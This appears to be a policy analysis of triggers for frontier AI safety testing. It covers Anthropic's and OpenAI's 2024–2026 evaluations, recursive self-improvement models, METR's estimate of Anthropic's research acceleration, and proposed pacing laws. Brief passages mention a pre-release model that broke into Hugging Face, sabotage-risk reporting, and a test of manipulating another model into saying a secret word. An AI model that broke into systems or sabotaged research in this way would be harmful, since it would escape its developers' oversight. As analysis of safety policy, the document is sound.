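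Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8x or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5x or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 passed by that standard. But the groups were small, and Anthropic's margins of 13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group allow for any uplift from about 1.3x to 6.3x.

The other results were mixed. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as evidence for ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. On 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat experts on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors.

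The outcome depended on whether Anthropic could show that each model was far enough below the threshold. It could do this for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

It is hard to tell whether compute played any part in prompting the tests. The system card's description of the models' training gives no compute figure, and its overview of the release decision says that the policy required full tests before the release of frontier models. The six-month rule did not yet apply, because Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet about three months earlier. If effective compute had risen fourfold since then, the compute rule would have required the tests, but outsiders can't check whether it had. Anthropic released both models together, so only the tests, and not a time-based rule, could show which one needed ASL-3.

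In August 2025 Anthropic applied the same policy to a smaller update, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the model met neither condition for being "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the company didn't have to repeat the full tests, though it voluntarily ran automated ones. An error in this judgment would have done limited damage, since Opus 4.1 already had ASL-3 protections. An error in the preliminary check would matter much more for a model just below a threshold, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had pointed out that the policy promised such checks only "routinely", without a deadline.

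### OpenAI's largest model and its first "high" ratings

OpenAI's 2025 releases are close to a natural experiment on the argument it made in 2023. It released its largest model in February, and that summer it released two systems that it treated as more dangerous.

| Release | Date | Biological-risk rating | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | Very likely more than GPT-5 |
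| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | No published figure |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High for the reasoning version, as a precaution | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 |

OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model but "not a frontier model", because it added no new frontier capabilities beyond those of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium for biological risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, was the first OpenAI product rated high in this area. A high rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

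The compute comparison uses Epoch AI's estimates for each model's final training run. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost a little less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. It thought OpenAI had chosen a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because of competition. New reasoning methods need many experiments, which would have taken too long on a model the size of GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

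If the estimates are right, OpenAI raised its biological-risk rating from medium to high while the compute for its main model fell. A trigger based on growth in raw training compute would have gone off for GPT-4.5, if we measure from GPT-4, but not for GPT-5.

But a rating can rise for reasons other than capability. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was taking a precautionary approach. It used the same wording for GPT-5. *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis from the website AI Lab Watch, found that the agent scored about the same on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as o3, an earlier reasoning model. Some of the change from medium to high may therefore reflect greater caution. However, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that the agent appeared riskier than previous models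 on certain tests.

OpenAI also changed its rating system between these releases. The *GPT-4.5 system card* used the older levels, which limited deployment by a model's risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and defined "high" by a model's capability, with safeguards required before deployment. So the two ratings don't measure quite the same thing. This probably doesn't explain the whole change in rating, because OpenAI also said in the April document that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. That judgment presumably covered GPT-4.5.

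A third complication is that ChatGPT agent's rating applies to the whole system, which combines a model with tools. The tools may account for some of the risk. That fits OpenAI's original argument, but it makes the rating weak evidence of what reasoning training alone achieved.

### Comparing models on the same tests

The GPT-4.5 system card avoids many of these problems because OpenAI compared the model directly with its reasoning models. On most tests of dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini (a small reasoning model) and deep research (an agent that searches the web and writes reports).

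| Test | GPT-4.5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing laboratory protocols, open-ended answers | 18% | o1 24%, deep research 28% |
| Fixing real software problems | 38% | Deep research 68% |
| Agent tasks, such as setting up a server | 40% | Deep research 78% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology | 72% | Deep research 72% |
| Getting another model to say a secret word | 72% | Deep research 24%, without browsing |

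Larger-scale pretraining still helped in some areas. GPT-4.5 scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on virology troubleshooting, about as well as every OpenAI model since o1, and it was the best at getting another model to say a secret word. But compute was a poor way to rank OpenAI's models by most of the abilities the company was worried about, which is a stronger finding than the change in ratings alone.

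METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and placed it between GPT-4o and o1 on tests of autonomy and AI research. It estimated that the model could complete about half of tasks that take people 30 minutes. But METR had only seven days with the model and used agent software it had optimized for o1, so GPT-4.5 might have done better with software optimized for it.

This wasn't unique to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A trigger set at four times GPT-4's raw training FLOP would have missed o3. Models that used more compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat the best ones.

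Transformer reports that each earlier GPT generation was about 100 times as large as the last, and that another such step would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. That implies about 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so three times as much would be 3 × 10²⁵. California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore probably have missed both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would have been much more likely to cover them.

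Epoch AI's estimates cover only final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A trigger based on a company's total research compute might therefore have gone off when one based on a single model didn't. But that total would rise steadily as the company grew, and it wouldn't show which model to test. Epoch AI also expected training compute to start growing again, so raw compute may become a better guide than it was in 2025.

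### How well the tests worked

A trigger is useful only if the tests that follow are good. Of the problems Anthropic disclosed in its October 2024 review, the missing elicitation was more serious than the three-day delay, because it could have lowered the models' scores. Anthropic had recorded these gaps in an internal report and began tracking them systematically. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in its policy without updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were better, and rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity.

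Refusals also made capabilities harder to measure. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic used internal techniques to get around refusals, but warned that the model might still hedge its answers and so appear less capable than a version without safety training. By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic was testing versions without safety training and giving models search tools, biology software and more time to reason. But the bioweapons planning trial still used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final model.

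Some tests had also become too easy. Experts average 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, and Anthropic treated that score as a warning level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded that score, so the test could no longer help Anthropic decide whether Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. A test of creative biology had no clear passing score, and Anthropic worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small improvements hides the fact that models have crossed an important threshold.

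As of May 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own because it had given priority to biology, and it relied partly on analysis by British and American government institutes. A compute rule, a calendar and a capability check would all have started the same set of tests, so no trigger would have filled this gap.

The difficulty later spread to AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic was trying to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had already warned in the system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, that this was getting harder to rule out. To prepare for the problem, it had written a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, which it finalized in October 2025 with an outside review by METR (Anthropic, 2025).

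Anthropic's promise to write such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 proved more useful than the threshold. Telling that one model is better than another is often easier than telling whether it could replace a junior researcher, so a trigger based on the comparison can still prompt safety work when the tests for the threshold are inconclusive.

### Comparisons between models in 2026

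Anthropic has also used comparisons to decide that a model needs less investigation. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card. Claude Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June 2026.

Anthropic (2026) called Sonnet 5 the most capable Sonnet model so far, but said it did not advance the company's overall frontier. Because Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test, Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

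This saves a lot of work, but it works only if Anthropic judged Mythos 5 correctly. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. A comparison of general capability can also miss new risks. Sonnet 5 posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, although Anthropic still considered that risk very low.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September after what it described as "substantial post-training". The release came after the latest Risk Report's coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic's comparison of the model with its earlier ones determined whether it needed an extra analysis before the next report.

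OpenAI's August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 shows how quickly a high capability rating can become routine. The company introduced new versions of two models, Sol and Luna, to ChatGPT, while its coding and work products kept the July versions with the same names. OpenAI treated the new versions as high capability in both cybersecurity and biology. It had given its first high biology rating to a specialized agent thirteen months earlier, and was now applying that rating to a general update of ChatGPT that also gave free users a new default model.

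Once ordinary releases get a high rating, OpenAI can no longer use that rating to identify which ones deserve extra attention. The next useful threshold is the "critical" level, and that same month OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity.

### Which trigger would have gone off

The table applies four triggers to the main releases. The six-month deadline runs from the release of the last comparable model, because the exact dates of full tests are often unknown. Effective compute is the measure of pretraining progress that Anthropic used.

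| Release | Fourfold raw compute | Fourfold effective compute | Six-month deadline | Testing at release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No | No | September 2024 | Yes, voluntary | ASL-2 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Probably, from GPT-4 | Probably, from GPT-4 | August 2025 | Yes | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | August 2025 | Yes | ASL-3, as a precaution |
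| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | October 2025 | Yes | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No, from GPT-4.5 | Uncertain, since much of the gain came after pretraining | January 2026 | Yes | High, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | No | No | November 2025 | Automated tests only, voluntary | ASL-3 kept |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | May 2026 | Yes | AI research threshold not crossed, but hard to rule out |
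| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | January 2027 | Yes | High in biology and cybersecurity |

Whether a model passes a compute trigger depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-4.5 was a large step up in compute from GPT-4, but it did worse than o1 on most of the relevant tests. A developer that measured effective compute by performance on those tests, with o1 as the last tested model, might have found no increase.

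The six-month deadline would have come after release in every row, because the companies released new models less than six months apart. If a developer tested only on fixed dates six months apart and released models at random times between them, a new model would be available for three months on average before its first full test. A three-month deadline would have fallen close to the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4. Scheduled testing is therefore a reasonable backstop for models already in use, but a poor substitute for testing before release.

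Testing at release worked best in these cases, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate compute or decide in advance whether a model is much better. But a model can be dangerous before release, like the one that broke into Hugging Face. A compute multiple or a fixed date during training could trigger a test of such a model earlier than a release rule would.

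## Whether AI research by AI could raise capability at fixed compute

Human researchers found most of the better methods described so far. If AI systems took over that research, each improvement could speed up the search for the next one, and capability might rise quickly while a company's stock of chips barely changed. A trigger based on growth in raw training compute might then never go off.

AI research by AI could raise capability at fixed compute through a feedback loop. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Those researchers find further improvements, which allow still more research. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The loop doesn't have to accelerate, though, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

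### When the loop speeds up

Let R be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the algorithms it has produced. A simple model is

A = R^r

so each doubling of R multiplies A by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research, and that doubling A doubles how much research the same chips can do in a month. Each doubling of R then takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI researchers work 2^r times as fast. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, and the next doubling takes less time. If r is less than 1, it takes more time.

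In the table, the first doubling takes a year, and the company upgrades its AI researchers only at the end of each doubling.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of research | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Efficiency gain after all three | 23x in 26 months | 2.8x in 53 months |

With r = 1.5, the doubling times keep shrinking by the same proportion and add up to only 41 months, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. The formula must therefore fail at some point, for example when algorithms can't be made much better, but it could hold for long enough to matter.

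A burst of faster progress doesn't prove that r is above 1. A company that suddenly gets ten times as much research labor will speed up even if r is 0.5, but the speedup will then fade as ideas get harder to find.

Estimates of r have not settled the question. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers got values on both sides of 1 for several kinds of software. Forethought reviewed similar evidence in 2025 and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The question remains open partly because r depends on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. If research input had grown 2.5x a year, an efficiency gain of 1.57x a year would imply an r of about 0.5, while a gain of 3x would imply 1.2.

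### Whether experiments need more chips

The simple model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI most tests use a lot of computation. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labor makes progress only 3.5 times as fast.

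With a fixed number of chips, r therefore has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to accelerate. In the example where r was 1.5, the doubling times would now be 12, 13.5 and 15 months, so the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can catch bugs before a run starts, stop a failing run early, and learn more from small models. More efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs. In Greenblatt's model, if each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run only about 20% more experiments, an r of 1.5 would again be just enough for the loop to accelerate.

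How much compute a company can save by running smaller experiments depends on how well they predict the results of large ones. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past efficiency gains to inventions that help more at larger scale. An AI research team restricted to small experiments might find hundreds of minor improvements but miss an invention as important as the Transformer. However, the improvements in the GPT-2 training contest worked about as well on a model twelve times larger.

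Greenblatt's formula may also overestimate the speedup, because it lets extra labor make up for missing compute without limit. If half the time in every project goes to waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025, using data from four leading AI companies. They found that labor could readily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, so the main disagreement about the loop remains open.

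### Anthropic's test for a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's policy uses the loop's effect on overall progress instead of an estimate of r. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

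The policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubled rate of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3x the compute and 3x the algorithmic efficiency, for a 9x "effective scaleup". Two such years in one would bring a scaleup of about 9 × 9 = 81x.

This standard is hard to meet if the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If compute still grows 3x, efficiency has to improve 27x in the year instead of 3x, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old rate. If compute doesn't grow at all, efficiency has to improve 81x, or four years' worth.

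A trigger set at a fourfold rise in raw compute would work very badly at that pace. If training compute still grew 3x a year, the trigger would take about 15 months to go off, as usual, but effective compute would have risen 256-fold by then instead of 16-fold. A trigger set at a fourfold rise in effective compute would go off in less than four months.

Anthropic also requires a plausible case that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. If the company bought far more chips or hired thousands of people, progress might double without any feedback loop, and would stop accelerating when the money ran out. The word "plausible" sets a low bar, which is sensible because a company can rarely separate these causes with confidence. But the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

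Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the revisions show why. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier, since doubling one input to research doesn't usually double the output. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that the threshold requires aggregate capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would without significant contributions from AI.

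Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress from 9x to 3x a year without AI's help, but AI research brings it back up to 9x. Version 3.1 counts this as a doubling, because two years of progress at 3x a year (3 × 3 = 9) would happen in one. But an outside observer would see no acceleration. In July, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors kept slowing progress as AI sped it up, the trend might continue without accelerating.

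The revision makes sense for detecting a runaway loop, but it makes the threshold less sensitive to the case OpenAI described in 2023. Suppose Anthropic's training compute stopped growing and AI compressed two years of algorithmic progress into one, raising the rate from 3x to 9x a year. Capability would rise quickly without more compute, but the acceleration condition would not be met because total progress would be no faster than before. Only the condition about replacing the whole research staff might still apply.

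### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of AI's effect on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

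The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

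METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

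In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI really has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labor and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or roughly 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's guess for the current figure to about 10x.

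Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12x, close to the 10x estimate, but I give this agreement little weight. The 10x figure assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't also be evidence that AI did. Self-reports are also unreliable. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research, it thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

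Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to chips. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tripling the speed of software progress takes about 7.4 times the labor under Greenblatt's formula if research compute stays on its old path, but only 3 times if research compute also triples. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half after allowing for growth in research compute.

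METR measured a company whose computing resources were growing quickly. If Tadepalli is right, a company that couldn't add chips would have sped up much less. METR did not find any bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has the least information about bottlenecks, which are the most important point in the argument.

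*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in private than its public August report suggested. In the private version, the company said its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it, shortly before Anthropic disclosed the same conclusion.

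Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year at double speed doesn't show whether it will compound, because we would expect the same early in a runaway loop or after a large, one-time increase in research labor. More data from 2027 could help distinguish the two, although by then a runaway loop would be well advanced.

### A waiting period between generations

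Because of that timing problem, some people propose limiting the pace of progress rather than the size of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a federal law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

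Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. The wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A wait acts directly on the feedback loop. It works the same way whether the new model came from more chips or a better algorithm, and it has more effect as progress speeds up. The company can continue its research with the previous model during the wait, but the drawback is that its AI researchers are always a little out of date. A 75-day wait leaves them behind by a factor of about 1.6 when effective compute grows 9x a year, and about 2.5 when it grows 81x a year.

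By the same calculation, a 14-day wait forgoes a gain of less than 1.2x, even at 81x a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, there are six more generations of Claude before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, whereas six 90-day waits would total almost a year and a half. That would be a much more serious delay, though it still wouldn't guarantee that anyone had solved the safety problems by then.

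Another objection is that a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If it releases five modest updates to its researchers, none may count as "much stronger" than the one before. A law could fix this by requiring each update to be compared with the last model that completed a full wait, just as Anthropic's reporting rule uses an earlier fixed point for comparison. The law would also need to have someone other than the company make the comparison.

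Competition is a harder problem. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next generation by at least six weeks, until January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called that a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal law would put those companies on an equal footing, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. There is little sign of agreement at home either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

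### Limits on capability growth and research compute

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities themselves grow. In principle this is the most complete answer to OpenAI's 2023 argument, because the limit would apply whether the growth came from chips, algorithms or tools.

The growth is difficult to measure. METR had internal data and weeks of access, and its estimates of Anthropic's acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A company near its limit would dispute the method, and might try less hard to draw out its models' abilities. A regulator would also not learn that a model had exceeded the limit until after the company had trained it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 27-fold in that time at the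 normal rate and 729-fold at the doubled rate.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, avoids the need to measure capability. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research, and would add a waiting period like Amodei's. Both rules would take effect on 1 April 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

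If chips limit the loop as much as Tadepalli thinks, a cap on research compute would be effective. Halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress by about 27% in Greenblatt's model. The bill's cap also covers the chips that run AI agents, so if AI did all the research labor, halving the compute for both experiments and agents would halve the pace. But if AI researchers need far fewer experiments, the cap would have to be much stricter to have the same effect. Companies could also choose how to measure their computing power, and independent checks would not begin until October 2028.

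Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors. One of their two main concerns is that both rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and they think a new model below that threshold could probably already outperform the older, larger models that the company would be allowed to use after waiting several months.

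Whether they are right depends on how fast efficiency is improving and how large the older models are. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year, a model just under the line would match one trained six months earlier with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but matching one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take a full year. At the 27x a year that a doubled rate of progress could require, matching the 10²⁶ FLOP model would take a little over eight months. Distillation could shorten either period. Lifland and colleagues recommend that legislators remove or revise the exemption, since the algorithmic progress that the bill is meant to slow would also make the bill easier to avoid.
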